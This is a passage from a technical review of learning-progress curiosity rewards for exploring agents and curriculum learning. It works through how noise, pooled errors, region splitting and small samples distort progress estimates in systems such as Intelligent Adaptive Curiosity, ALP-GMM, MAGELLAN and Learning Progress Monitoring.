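A slowly updated reference can measure something other than progress. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) train a slow network to predict the size of the error, then reward a simulated robot arm when the actual error is larger than predicted. Adding this reward to one for images the robot couldn't yet reconstruct cut the final reconstruction error by 14.5%, compared with 6.8% when they added raw prediction error instead. The slow network can learn to expect high errors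 from noise, but the method rewards unusually large errors, not improvement.

### Progress per trial and progress per hour

Dividing the two-window estimate by *w* gives progress per trial of the activity. But an average that fades with every training step, or an older copy of the learner that moves with every update, measures progress over the learner's total training time. The two measures differ when the learner divides its time unevenly. If it practises the learnable activity on one trial in ten, the error rate falls by 0.005 per trial of practice but by only 0.0005 per trial overall. Ranking activities by overall progress therefore favours whatever the learner already practises most.

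Trials can also take different amounts of time. Suppose a trial of the learnable activity lasts a minute and a trial of the slow one lasts a second. The learner gains fifty times more per trial from the learnable activity, but in a minute of practice it gains 0.006 from the slow activity and only 0.005 from the learnable one. A learner short of time should therefore compare gains per minute spent on each activity.

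### Estimates for activities left alone

When the learner stops practising an activity, it gets no new errors, so the two-window estimate doesn't change. This matters most when the estimate is too low, because the learner may drop the activity and never find out that this was a mistake. An overestimate leads to more practice, which tends to correct it. With 43-trial windows, the first estimate for the slow activity is below zero about 48% of the time. A learner that practises only activities with positive estimates would then never return to it.

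The estimate can also become wrong without any measurement error. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that past progress describes the learner at an earlier time, and that training on one task can change how quickly the learner improves on another. An activity that was too hard last month may now be easy, or the learner may have forgotten what it knew and have much to relearn.

One remedy is to test every activity regularly, as one of Gaven and colleagues' comparison methods does by pausing training to measure performance on each goal. This keeps the estimates current, but 43 test attempts on each of 100 activities would use 4,300 trials every time. Occasional random choices use fewer trials. Gaven and colleagues' own system starts by making every choice at random and reduces the share to a fifth during training. But with 100 activities and a fifth of trials chosen at random, a neglected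 activity would come up about once in 500 trials, so filling two 43-trial windows would take about 43,000 trials. By then, the oldest results would describe a much less experienced learner.

MAGELLAN, Gaven and colleagues' system, can estimate progress on a goal without waiting for that goal's own record to fill. A language model learns to predict the agent's chance of success on every goal, and the system compares its current predictions with those of a saved earlier version. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, practice on one can update the estimates for others that the agent hasn't tried recently. In a text-based test world, the agent mastered every goal, while agents with separate estimates for each goal did not.

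## How the division into activities creates or hides progress

In the calculations so far, the learner had a list of activities, each with its own record of errors. A robot in a room has only a stream of sensor readings and motor commands, and it can't compare old errors with new ones until they are grouped by activity.

### What goes wrong when errors are pooled

Suppose a robot keeps a single record for everything it does. Some of its situations are noisy, with an error rate of 0.5, and the others are easy, with an error rate of 0. The robot has already learned all it can about both. At first 80% of the situations it visits are noisy, and later only 20% are:

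- average error at first: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40
- average error later: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10

The pooled error falls by 0.30 without any learning, as the average loss did for the learner that switched from the fair coin to the bent one. This drop is larger than the peak estimate for the learnable activity, which was 0.215 with 43-trial windows. If the robot kept separate records for noisy and easy situations, neither would show any progress.

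Pooling can also hide real learning. When a robot leaves a mastered activity for the learnable one, its error rate jumps from 0 to 0.5, which looks like a loss in a pooled record. With 43-trial windows, the pooled estimate of progress stays negative for nearly 70 trials, by which time the robot has learned about two-thirds of the activity.

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, describe a robot that bumps into a wall and can't predict how it will bounce. It then stops and looks at the wall, which is easy to predict, so its prediction error drops, and this drop is treated as progress. They expected a robot that keeps a single error record for all its activities to alternate between bumping into the wall and looking at it.

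Whether the robot gains reward by alternating depends on how it scores the return to its old mix of situations. In the example above, signed progress subtracts 0.30 on the return, so a round trip gives a total reward of zero. Clipped progress gives 0.30 for every round trip, and absolute progress gives 0.60. The robot that Oudeyer and Kaplan describe uses signed progress and looks only one action ahead. Its options then differ only in the next error, so by their formula it should choose whatever it can predict best. Apart from some random actions, it would probably stay in front of the wall, where it would also learn very little.

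A pooled record of errors causes no trouble while a robot does only one kind of thing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that earlier systems had faced only such cases, for example a robot that moved its head and learned to predict where bright spots would appear. With a pooled record, a robot that tries to grip an object and then turns to watch someone move would compare its errors at two unrelated tasks. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent avoided this because its world had only 100 states, so it could compare errors in exactly the same state. With continuous sensor readings, no two situations are exactly the same, so the robot needs a way to decide which are similar enough to compare.

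### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

The solution in the 2007 paper, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, lets the robot divide up its own experience. It begins with one region that covers everything the robot can sense and do. The robot stores each experience as a set of sensor readings, an action and the readings that followed. Once a region holds more than 250 experiences, the system cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or motor variable, such as the speed of the left wheel. It picks the variable and the value that minimise

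*n*₁*v*₁ + *n*₂*v*₂

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of experiences on the two sides of the cut, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the readings that followed. The cut therefore tends to group experiences with similar outcomes.

Each region has its own predictor, trained only on experiences in that region. In the experiments, the predictor finds the most similar stored experience and predicts the same outcome. Each region also keeps its own list of squared errors. Progress is the average of the 26 errors ending 15 trials ago, minus the average of the latest 26. The two averages share 11 errors, which cancel, so the estimate depends only on the oldest 15 and newest 15 errors in a run of 41. Only trials in that region count, no matter how many the robot spends elsewhere in between.

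To choose an action, the robot lists candidates and finds the region each would fall into. It takes the candidate whose region showed the most progress when the robot was last there. It makes some choices at random, so it also records a few new errors in neglected regions.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this in a simulated room with a two-wheeled robot and a toy that reacted to the robot's sounds. The robot set its two wheel speeds and the pitch of the sound, and had to predict how far away the toy would be afterwards. Low sounds made the toy move at random. Middle sounds made it stop, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds in a way the robot could learn, though not quickly. High sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. The robot had no information about these three ranges, or even about pitch having a different kind of effect from wheel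 speed.

For the first 250 steps, the robot had only one region and used the whole range of pitches equally. The first cut separated the high sounds from the rest, and the robot then made mostly high sounds. A later cut separated the low sounds from the middle ones. When the robot could predict the toy's jump almost perfectly, it switched to the middle sounds and spent about 85% of its time on them, varying its wheel speeds. After the opening phase, it rarely made the low sounds, which it could learn nothing useful about.

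Oudeyer and colleagues also measured how well the progress-seeking robot predicted the effects of middle sounds, compared with a robot that acted at random and one that chose the action with the largest expected error. The random robot learned fastest at first, because a third of its sounds were in the middle range while the progress-seeking robot was still exploring the high ones. After about 3,000 actions, the progress-seeking robot's error dropped sharply. Over 100 runs, it reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times sooner than the random robot, and that accuracy was slightly better. This is a proper test of the noise argument, since the robot was free to choose a source of noise. However, the noise was easy to isolate, because two cuts on one motor variable were enough.

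Splitting a region can itself create false progress, which complicates the account of why the robot started with the high sounds. Both halves inherit the parent's whole list of errors, so the pooling problem returns for a while. Suppose the parent region was half noise, with an error of 0.5, and half easy situations, with an error of 0, so its average was 0.25. In the easy half, new errors of 0 then follow inherited errors averaging 0.25, so it shows false progress, with a peak of about 0.14, until it has 41 errors of its own. The noisy half shows an equally false decline. Oudeyer and colleagues saw a similar pattern after the first cut, when the error fell sharply for high sounds and rose for the others. Some of that fall was probably learning, but part of it would have appeared even if the robot had already mastered the high sounds.

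A second experiment used a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat. The dog could turn its head, bite and bash, and its sensors detected whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. One toy could be bitten and another could be bashed. In the run described in detail, the dog first acted at random and then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit and bashed in all directions, mostly without touching anything. It later began to aim its bites at the toy it could bite, and later still its blows at the toy it could bash.

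Each run with the real dog took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions and used them to build a simulation, which they ran 200 times. The full sequence, from looking around to well-aimed biting and bashing, appeared in 34% of the runs. The simulated dog went through a period of reliable biting in every run and a period of reliable bashing in 78%, though nobody had programmed it to do either. But the researchers put no deliberate source of noise on the mat and tested no other curiosity reward there, so the experiment is better evidence about the order in which skills appear than about avoiding randomness.

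### Regions that are too large or too small

If a region is too large, noise can hide the robot's progress on the learnable part. Suppose a tenth of the situations in a region belong to the learnable activity, the rest are tosses of a fair coin, and the robot visits them in those proportions. As before, practising the learnable activity on one trial in ten lowers its error rate by only 0.0005 per trial of any kind. That activity also has only a tenth of the weight in the region's average error rate, which therefore falls by 0.00005 per trial. In general, if the learnable share is *f*, the region's rate of progress is *f*² times what it would be if the region contained only the learnable activity.

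Detecting such slow progress would take two windows of about 930 trials each, according to the formula for the time window. If the robot stayed, it would master the activity in about 1,000 trials, well before it had filled both windows. But a robot that follows its estimates has little reason to stay, because the region is almost indistinguishable from pure noise for most of that time.

Smaller regions avoid this but need far more trials. If a designer describes each task by 12 numbers and splits the range of each number in half once, there are 4,096 regions. With 43-trial windows, the learner needs 86 trials per region, or about 350,000 in total, to estimate progress in all of them. Estimates from fewer trials would mostly reflect chance.

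Small regions also keep the robot from applying what it learns in one region to another. In Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, each region's predictor is trained only on that region's experiences, even if the same rule governs neighbouring regions. Oudeyer and colleagues accepted this because a single predictor tends to forget old skills as it learns new ones. They mention a variant with one shared predictor and a separate error list for each region. This would let the robot generalise its predictions, but it would still need a series of errors from each region to estimate progress there.

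### Who draws the borders

The designer can draw the borders between activities, and Gaven and colleagues included this option in their tests of MAGELLAN. Their text world, Little-Zoo, has goals that range from grasping an object to growing a carnivore. 80% of the goals were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed, such as water for a plant. The designers made one group for each of four families of goals and a fifth for everything impossible. Agents with these groups learned faster than all the others, but Gaven and colleagues say the method would fail totally if each family also included its impossible goals. The designers had therefore already separated the impossible goals from the rest, which learning progress was meant to do.

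A splitting rule needs less help, but it may split on the wrong property. The 2007 rule uses how much outcomes vary rather than how well the robot can predict them. A fair coin and a light that alternates between on and off at each step have the same average and variance, so separating them gains nothing under the rule, even though the robot could learn to predict the light perfectly and the coin not at all. In the toy experiment, the rule worked well partly because the easy sounds all led to nearly the same distance.

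*R-IAC* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2009) reworked the system for spaces with large unlearnable parts. The new version divides the space by differences in progress, which is closer to what the learner needs to know, but it has to estimate progress before it has good regions in which to measure it. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, note that this version tends to split the space too much, and they had to limit the splitting for their own comparison.

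Portelas and colleagues' alternative, ALP-GMM, redraws the borders as training goes on. The program chooses obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot, each described by the average height of its stumps and the distance between them. After each attempt, it finds the most similar earlier course and takes the absolute difference between the two rewards as the new course's progress. It then fits between two and ten overlapping clouds (Gaussian distributions) to the latest 250 courses, using height, spacing and progress as coordinates, so each cloud tends to group courses with similar layouts and similar progress. The program usually draws the next course from one of the clouds, favouring those with high average progress, but it picks one fifth of courses at random. It fits new clouds at regular intervals, so a poorly placed border doesn't last, whereas a cut in Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity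 is permanent.

The hardest test used a walker with short legs, for which most courses were impossible. These were the shares of test courses it had mastered after 20 million steps:

| How the program chose courses | Courses mastered |
|---|---|
| Schedule written by hand, from easy to hard | over 20% |
| ALP-GMM | 14.9% |
| An earlier method that also fits clouds | 10.6% |
| R-IAC, with limits on splitting | 8.6% |

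All three progress methods did significantly better than random choice. ALP-GMM also did significantly better than R-IAC, but its lead over the earlier cloud method was not statistically significant. The hand-written schedule did best because it started with the few courses the walker could manage. When the walker had legs of normal length, ALP-GMM did better than the hand-written schedule.

This evidence is indirect for the noise argument. The unlearnable courses were ones the walker couldn't cross, so its reward on them probably changed little. A course with a random reward would be more of a problem, because absolute differences between single results don't average out to zero.

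Another criticism of ALP-GMM is that it treats equal changes in reward as equal progress. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) argues that a rise from a very low reward to a slightly higher one may not mean that the agent has improved. It therefore gives more weight to changes at the high end of the reward scale. In Minecraft, Kanitscheider and colleagues instead gave more weight to changes at the low end. Even a good division into activities doesn't settle which weighting is right.

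### When the goals are images

Similar courses have similar heights and spacings, so they are easy to group. Images are harder to group because two views of the same chair can differ in nearly every pixel. *GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) presents a system for an agent whose goals are images it has seen before. The agent picks one and tries to reach a position with the same view.

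Their system passes each image through a network already trained to detect everyday objects, and groups images that produce similar outputs. For each group, it compares the agent's average success in the older and newer halves of its recent history. The agent chooses groups more often when its success in them is changing, and within the chosen group it prefers goals that look novel. Because the measure of success changes as the agent trains, the system rescores old attempts before comparing them, so that a change in scoring isn't mistaken for a change in skill.

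The test world had three rooms and a television that the agent could switch on to show images drawn at random from a collection of 50,000. A television image is a hopeless goal because the agent can't control which one appears. Kovač and colleagues tested two existing methods that choose goals for their novelty, first alone and then with their system added. One of the methods, Skew-Fit, has a setting for how strongly it prefers novelty.

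| Method for choosing goals | Score alone | Score with GRIMGEP | Television goals alone | Television goals with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting how often similar images appeared | 0.15 | 0.48 | 80% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, weaker preference for novelty | 0.33 | 0.52 | 45% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, stronger preference for novelty | 0.37 | 0.54 | 23% | 15% |

The score measures how well the objects in the agent's final view match those in the goal image, on test goals without the television. All three improvements were statistically significant over 15 runs.

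Grouping alone can explain the drop in television goals. When Kovač and colleagues ran the counting method with groups chosen at random instead of by learning progress, the agent still didn't choose too many television goals. If television images fill one group out of ten, random choice gives them a tenth of the goals, however many different images the screen shows. Measuring progress did help the agent explore the other rooms. Many of the early groups consisted mainly of views of a clock opposite the starting point, and with random choice the agent kept returning to the clock.

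The groups also depended on what the object detector had already learned, so its training in effect determined part of the division that a designer would otherwise have chosen. Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence restricts the system to realistic scenes.

### Replacing borders with similarity

MAGELLAN carries its estimates over between similar goals instead of dividing the goals into fixed groups. It learns which goals are similar from the agent's successes and failures. Gaven and colleagues object to fixed groups because they hide differences in skill within a group and ignore how practice in one group affects another. Before training, the language model's internal representation of the goals showed no useful structure. Afterwards, goals of the same family lay close together, and the impossible goals clustered by what made them impossible. When Gaven and colleagues kept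 the language model fixed, so that its representation of the goals couldn't change, the results were poor.

To check whether the estimates carried over to new goals, they used each method to predict the agent's success on goals it had never practised. The average error was 0.11 with MAGELLAN and 0.09 with the designers' groups. It was 0.53 with a separate record for each goal, because a goal without a record got a default prediction of zero. So MAGELLAN came close to the accuracy of the designers' groups without being given the family of each new goal. But Little-Zoo is deterministic, so its impossible goals always fail, and the test doesn't cover goals that sometimes succeed by luck.

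Similarity can also mislead the learner. MAGELLAN's predictions were worst for carnivore goals, with an error of 0.30, and it placed a few of these among the impossible goals. If the system has always predicted failure for a goal, it estimates zero progress there, and the agent will hardly ever choose that goal except at random.

The designers' groups also kept an advantage when the agent chose at random. Carnivore goals made up 0.1% of the total, so an agent that picks goals at random tries one about once in 1,000 choices, while an agent that first picks one of five groups at random tries one once in five. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals at a moment when the agent was making no progress anywhere, agents with the designers' groups found something new to learn sooner. When the goals were replaced while the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the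 new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and did about as well as the designers' groups.

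## When random fluctuation is counted as progress

However well a learner divides up its world, it has to judge each activity from a limited number of errors, and those errors fluctuate. When the learner predicts a fair coin, signed progress is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it averages zero. But many systems set the negative values to zero, ignore the sign, or favour the activity with the highest estimate, and each of these steps makes random fluctuation look like progress.

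### Absolute and clipped progress

Suppose the learner compares windows of 20 trials. By the variance formula for two windows, its progress estimate for a fair coin has a standard error of 0.158. The absolute value of a normally distributed quantity centred on zero averages √(2/π), or about 80%, of its standard deviation. Absolute progress on the coin therefore averages

2σ/√(π*w*)

which is about 0.13. It stays at that level for ever, because practice changes neither the scatter of the tosses nor the length of the window. Clipped progress keeps only the positive half of the fluctuation, so it averages about 0.06.

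| Activity, with 20-trial windows | Signed progress | Clipped progress | Absolute progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Slow | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Learnable, while it improves | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The learnable activity scores only slightly higher than the coin on absolute progress. If the learner estimates each once, the learnable activity scores higher 56% of the time, compared with 67% for signed progress. Clipping does less damage, because the learnable activity's average score is still twice the coin's.

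The coin's advantage grows as the learner improves at everything else. Once the learner has mastered the learnable activity, absolute progress there falls to zero, while the coin still scores 0.13. The slow activity starts level with the coin, but its errors scatter less as the learner makes fewer of them. When its error rate has fallen to 0.1, its absolute progress averages about 0.08, so a learner that follows the averages will go back to the coin before it has finished learning. Among activities where the learner has stopped improving, absolute progress is highest for the one with the most scattered errors, so it has nearly the same effect as the original reward for error.

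Longer windows reduce the coin's score, but slowly. Quadrupling the window length halves the score, which is still 0.09 with 43-trial windows and 0.02 with 585-trial windows.

The earlier limit on total reward disappears too, because it depended on declines cancelling improvements. Suppose a learner tosses the fair coin in blocks of 20 and compares each block's error rate with that of the block before. After 1,000 comparisons, the signed changes add up to the first block's error rate minus the last one's, which can't exceed 1. The absolute changes add up to about 125 and the clipped ones to about 63. Mastering the learnable activity yields a total reward of 0.5, which absolute changes on the coin reach after about four comparisons.

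Systems that choose training tasks often use these measures. Kanitscheider and colleagues define both for their Minecraft agent. They call the absolute difference between the fast and slow averages "bidirectional" progress and the clipped difference "unidirectional" progress. The absolute version also sends the agent back to tasks it is forgetting, and *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) defends it partly for this reason.

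A system that uses absolute values should average the errors before it drops the sign. ALP-GMM, the program that chose obstacle courses for a walking robot, drops the sign first. If a course gave a reward of 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, its absolute differences would average 0.5, no matter how many were averaged.

A learner can also detect changes in both directions without this bias by squaring the signed estimate and subtracting the part due to chance, 2σ²/*w*, which it can work out from the scatter of errors within each window. The result averages zero for the coin and 0.1², or 0.01, for the learnable activity. But single results for the coin scatter by about 0.035, so the learner needs longer windows or many repetitions to tell the two apart.

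### Choosing the highest estimate

Signed progress has its own bias when a learner compares many activities and picks the one that seems to be improving fastest. With ten fair coins and 20-trial windows, each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, or about 0.24. That is more than twice the true signal of the learnable activity. With a hundred coins, the highest estimate averages about 0.40. If a learner chooses among ten coins and the learnable activity by taking the highest estimate, it will pick a coin almost four times out of five.

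This bias does less lasting harm than the one from absolute values, because it affects the learner's existing estimates and not its later progress. If the learner tosses the winning coin another 40 times, fresh errors fill both windows and the new estimate averages zero. The learner then moves on to another coin whose old estimate happens to be high, so it loses time. It can avoid being misled about its rewards by choosing an activity using one set of trials and measuring progress on another. Somewhat longer windows also help a lot. The learnable activity's average signal exceeds the average highest estimate from ten coins once the windows reach 37 trials, and from a hundred coins once they reach 51.

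Combining absolute values with a preference for high estimates makes the problem worse. The highest absolute estimate among ten coins averages about 0.30. The curriculum in *OMNI* (2023), a method for choosing which tasks an agent should train on, combines the two in a softer form. It takes the absolute difference between two fading averages of success on each task and converts it to a z-score, the number of standard deviations the task lies above or below the average task. An S-shaped function of the z-score then sets how often the agent practises the task. A task two standard deviations above the average gets about seven times as much practice as a task two below. Because z-scores are relative, this ratio is the same when the differences are only noise.

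The same curriculum corrects for luck by subtracting the success rate of an agent that acts at random, then dividing by the room left for improvement. A task on which the agent succeeds only by chance, half the time, then correctly has an average score of zero. But the room left is 0.5, so the division doubles the task's fluctuations, and taking the absolute value makes them count as progress. The size of this effect depends on how many attempts go into each measurement of success.

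Small samples remain common in current work. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate progress on a task from at most seven unsmoothed success rates. Each rate covers at most the last five completed attempts in each copy of the environment. If each rate came from only five attempts, a straight line fitted to seven rates would typically rise or fall by about 0.25 from end to end on a task decided by a coin toss. They also start each task's history with an imaginary success rate of zero. That makes sense for tasks a beginner always fails, but on a task that can be completed by luck, the agent would seem to have improved as soon as it tried.

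### A margin for uncertainty

Lopes and colleagues dealt with fluctuation explicitly in 2012, in a method for agents that learn a model of their world and plan with it. For each combination of a state and an action, the agent keeps a record of the states that followed. CV stands for the average loss when the agent predicts each recorded outcome from all the others, the leave-one-out procedure described earlier. The agent then computes

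- estimated progress: ζ̂ = CV(record without the last *k* outcomes) − CV(full record)
- progress with a margin: ζ = ζ̂ + α√ν

Here ν is the average squared distance of the individual leave-one-out losses from their mean, and α is a constant that sets the size of the margin.

The raw estimate needs a margin. After 100 flips of the bent coin, a learner can expect to gain about 0.0005 nats from ten more. But luck alone typically shifts the average loss by about 0.022 nats when the last ten flips are added to the record, roughly forty times as much. After a few lucky outcomes, the agent could conclude that it had nothing left to learn. Lopes and colleagues therefore add the margin rather than subtract it, so that an agent keeps exploring while it is unsure.

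They build ζ into two existing methods. One of them, R-MAX, gives the agent an imagined maximum reward for every action it has tried fewer than *m* times in a given state, so that it tries each action often enough to learn what happens. *m* has to be set in advance, and with conservative settings it exceeds a million even for a world of 10 states and 5 actions. ζ-R-MAX instead gives the imagined reward until ζ falls below a threshold.

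The other method, the Bayesian Exploration Bonus, adds β/(1 + *c*) to the reward of an action the agent has tried *c* times, where β is a constant. Lopes and colleagues replace *c* with 1/√ζ. The square root makes sense because expected progress shrinks in proportion to 1/*c*², so without the margin, 1/√ζ would grow about as fast as *c*.

ζ-R-MAX also has a theoretical guarantee. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent acts noticeably worse than the best possible policy grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof applies to a fixed world with finitely many states and actions. It first shows that the model is nearly right when expected progress is small. It then shows that, with a suitable α, a small measured ζ makes small expected progress very likely. An agent that waits for a small ζ will therefore rarely stop exploring too early.

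### What the printed margin does to a bent coin

The margin as printed has a problem because ν is the variance of single losses, not of their average. More data makes the average more reliable but doesn't make single outcomes vary less. For a learner that predicts the bent coin's true odds, the standard deviation of single losses is 0.66 nats both after ten flips and after a million. On a fair coin, √ν goes to zero as the learner's prediction approaches even odds, because heads and tails then give the same loss.

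The agent would therefore lose interest in the fair coin but not in the bent one, although the bent coin is less random and the agent has learned both. With α = 1, ζ for the bent coin never settles below 0.66. The second method's bonus for that coin therefore stays at about 45% of β, which the original formula would give after little more than one flip. With a threshold below 0.66, ζ-R-MAX would never count the bent coin as known. A lower α would lower that limit but not remove it.

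This also leaves a gap in the guarantee. The proof shows that the agent's model is accurate wherever ζ is small, but efficiency also requires ζ to become small after a reasonable number of trials. With the printed margin, ζ may never become small.

The problem comes from a very loose inequality. Lopes and colleagues correctly say that the variance of the average loss is at most ν, but for *n* independent losses it is ν/*n*. Dividing by *n* would reduce the bent coin's margin to 0.066 nats after 100 flips, and it would keep falling. Even this margin is about three times the actual fluctuation of ζ̂, because the two averages share most of their outcomes. It is also more than a hundred times the expected progress. The corrected measure would eventually let the agent leave the coin, but for most of the time before then, ζ would depend mainly on how often the agent had flipped it, much like the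 visit counts it was supposed to replace.

### Three experiments in a small grid

Lopes and colleagues tested both methods in a grid of 25 states, where the agent could move in four directions or stop. The goal gave a reward of 1, and some states gave a penalty of 0.1. The shortest route ran through states where actions had unreliable effects, so the best policy was to go around them. The agent returned to the start every 30 steps. The researchers measured how much less reward the agent would get from the policy that was best under its learned model than from the truly best policy, averaged over 20 runs.

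In the first experiment, the two older methods had correct assumptions about the noise in each state. The two progress methods had no such information, but they also found the best policy and needed only moderately more steps. An agent that explored by occasional random actions didn't find it in a reasonable time. In the second experiment, the older methods had randomly chosen assumptions, and the progress methods still found the best policy but the older methods didn't. The older methods spent too long on states they already knew well and neglected others.

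After 900 steps of the third experiment, the effects of the actions changed in one state along the best route. The older methods had already counted enough visits there and didn't recover, but the progress methods explored the state again. By the printed formula, they can't have been responding to progress at first, because a sudden rise in the loss makes ζ̂ negative. The initial incentive to explore must have come from the margin, which grows when some losses are much larger than others.

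These results support using learning progress in place of visit counts when nobody knows in advance how noisy each state is. They are weaker evidence on whether an agent can resist a source of noise, because the agents had a goal to reach and none of those compared sought out prediction errors.

As printed, the description of the grid also makes the "noisy" states more predictable than the others. Lopes and colleagues drew the probabilities of what follows each action from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities. They give its parameter as 0.1 for the noisy states and 1.0 for the others. A small parameter tends to put nearly all the probability on one outcome. If an action can lead to five states, a parameter of 0.1 gives an average entropy of 0.46 nats, and 1.0 gives 1.28. The two values may have been swapped in the text, but anyone rebuilding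 the experiment has to guess.

Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024) tried to rebuild it in *[∼Re] Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* and succeeded only in part, which they attribute to missing information in the original protocol. They tested several interpretations of the text and tuned the parameters for each to match the published figures as closely as possible. This partial replication doesn't refute the 2012 results, but it is a reason not to rely on them heavily.

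### Learning Progress Monitoring

A more recent system tackles the fluctuation by smoothing one side of the comparison. Hou and colleagues presented Learning Progress Monitoring at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. It trains two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

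*r* = error model's prediction − actual error of the current dynamics model

where both errors are the logarithm of the mean squared error over the whole observation. The error model learns from a short queue of recent errors, and the agent gets no curiosity reward until that queue is full.

On a random source with nothing left to learn, an accurate error model predicts the average error, so the reward averages zero. Individual rewards still fluctuate because the second term is the error on a single observation. A reinforcement learning algorithm can average out these fluctuations as long as negative rewards are kept, as they are here. The size of the fluctuations depends on the kind of noise. For a screen of independent random pixels, the error is an average over thousands of values, so it hardly varies from frame to frame. For random photographs, the error of any fixed prediction varies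 much more.

With the logarithm, the reward depends on the ratio of the old error to the new one, so a noise floor reduces the reward instead of cancelling out as it does when one error is subtracted from the other. If the squared error falls from 0.2 to 0.1 where there is no noise, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If a noise floor of 1 is added to both errors, the reward for the same improvement is ln(1.2/1.1), or 0.09. An agent with this reward has an extra reason to prefer places with little noise, which should protect it from noise but may also steer it away from things it could learn in a noisy scene. Where there is no noise, the total reward has no fixed limit, since an error that halves with every update gives a reward of 0.69 each time.

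Hou and colleagues prove a theorem that connects an idealised form of the reward with information gain:

*r* ≥ information gain / *c*

where *c* is a positive constant. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They conclude that the reward is a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that the two rise and fall together.

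A lower bound on the reward doesn't guarantee that observations with more information earn more reward. Suppose one observation gives an information gain of 0.1 (after dividing by *c*) and a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0.2 and a reward of 0.3. Both satisfy the bound, yet the observation with more information earns less. The noise argument needs an upper bound that keeps the reward small whenever the information gain is small. The theorem covers only the case where the gain is exactly zero, and the gain never quite reaches zero for a learner that is still refining its estimate of a coin's odds.

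The theorem's idealised reward also differs from the one the agent receives. Its first term averages the error over all the models the learner considered possible before it saw the data, and both terms use the same data. The agent's reward compares a prediction based on one older model's past errors with the current model's error on a new observation. This reward is often negative, which is impossible in the theorem.

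A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary, because a reward based on a single older model could be negative even when the learner has gained information. The proof requires an older model that fits the data better than the current one. According to Hou and colleagues, however, the current model in practice fits the data best, or nearly so. If it fits best, no such older model exists and the counterexample fails. A reward that compares two models on the same outcomes, as Achiam and Sastry's does, also has the advantage of settling at exactly zero on noise. The case for the error model therefore has to rest on experiments.

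### Noise the agent can switch on

In the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, Hou and colleagues also tracked a rival method that rewards observations that are far from remembered ones. It rated the random image as more interesting until the end, because a randomly chosen digit often looks different from the ones before it.

In the next experiment, agents explored a simulated maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit and no reward except curiosity. One version had no noise. In another, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels, and in a third, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Over ten runs, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more in both cases than agents using any other method.

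Without noise, the rival that rewards distance from remembered observations covered the most places (1,276), according to the caption of Hou and colleagues' own figure, although they write that their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, did best there too. Its overall average of 1,347.6 implies that it covered about 1,269 places without noise, nearly as many as the rival. It also covered more of the maze with noise than without it, which the theory doesn't predict. This suggests that differences of about a hundred places may have other causes. Across all three versions, Learning Progress Monitoring led the second-best method by 95 places, or 7.6%.

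The harm is easier to see in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. Hou and colleagues removed the usual rewards and placed three new ones at random. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached over five runs.

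| What the method rewards | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Scaled distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Failure to match a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
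| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was available, but it ranked only fifth of seven without noise. Its 6-point lead over the disagreement method with noise is also uncertain. The figures vary by 14.6 points for learning progress and 5.0 for disagreement, and if these are standard deviations, the lead is less than one standard error. The evidence is much stronger against the method in the last row, the 2017 approach meant to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. It failed when the agent's own actions produced the noise, as in the maze with the television.

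The Atari tests used 128 random seeds. Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to each game, and in the noisy version an idle action replaced the picture with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of the six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *UpNDown*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The method based on distance between successive states scored highest in ordinary *Space Invaders* but scored zero once the photographs were available.

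An Atari score also depends on the game's own rewards, which give the agent a reason to stop looking at photographs, and on how well the agent learns from any reward. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), which proposes another stand-in for learning progress, separates these influences. It first tests which training examples a signal favours when the experimenter controls their difficulty and noise, and only then puts the signal into a complete agent.

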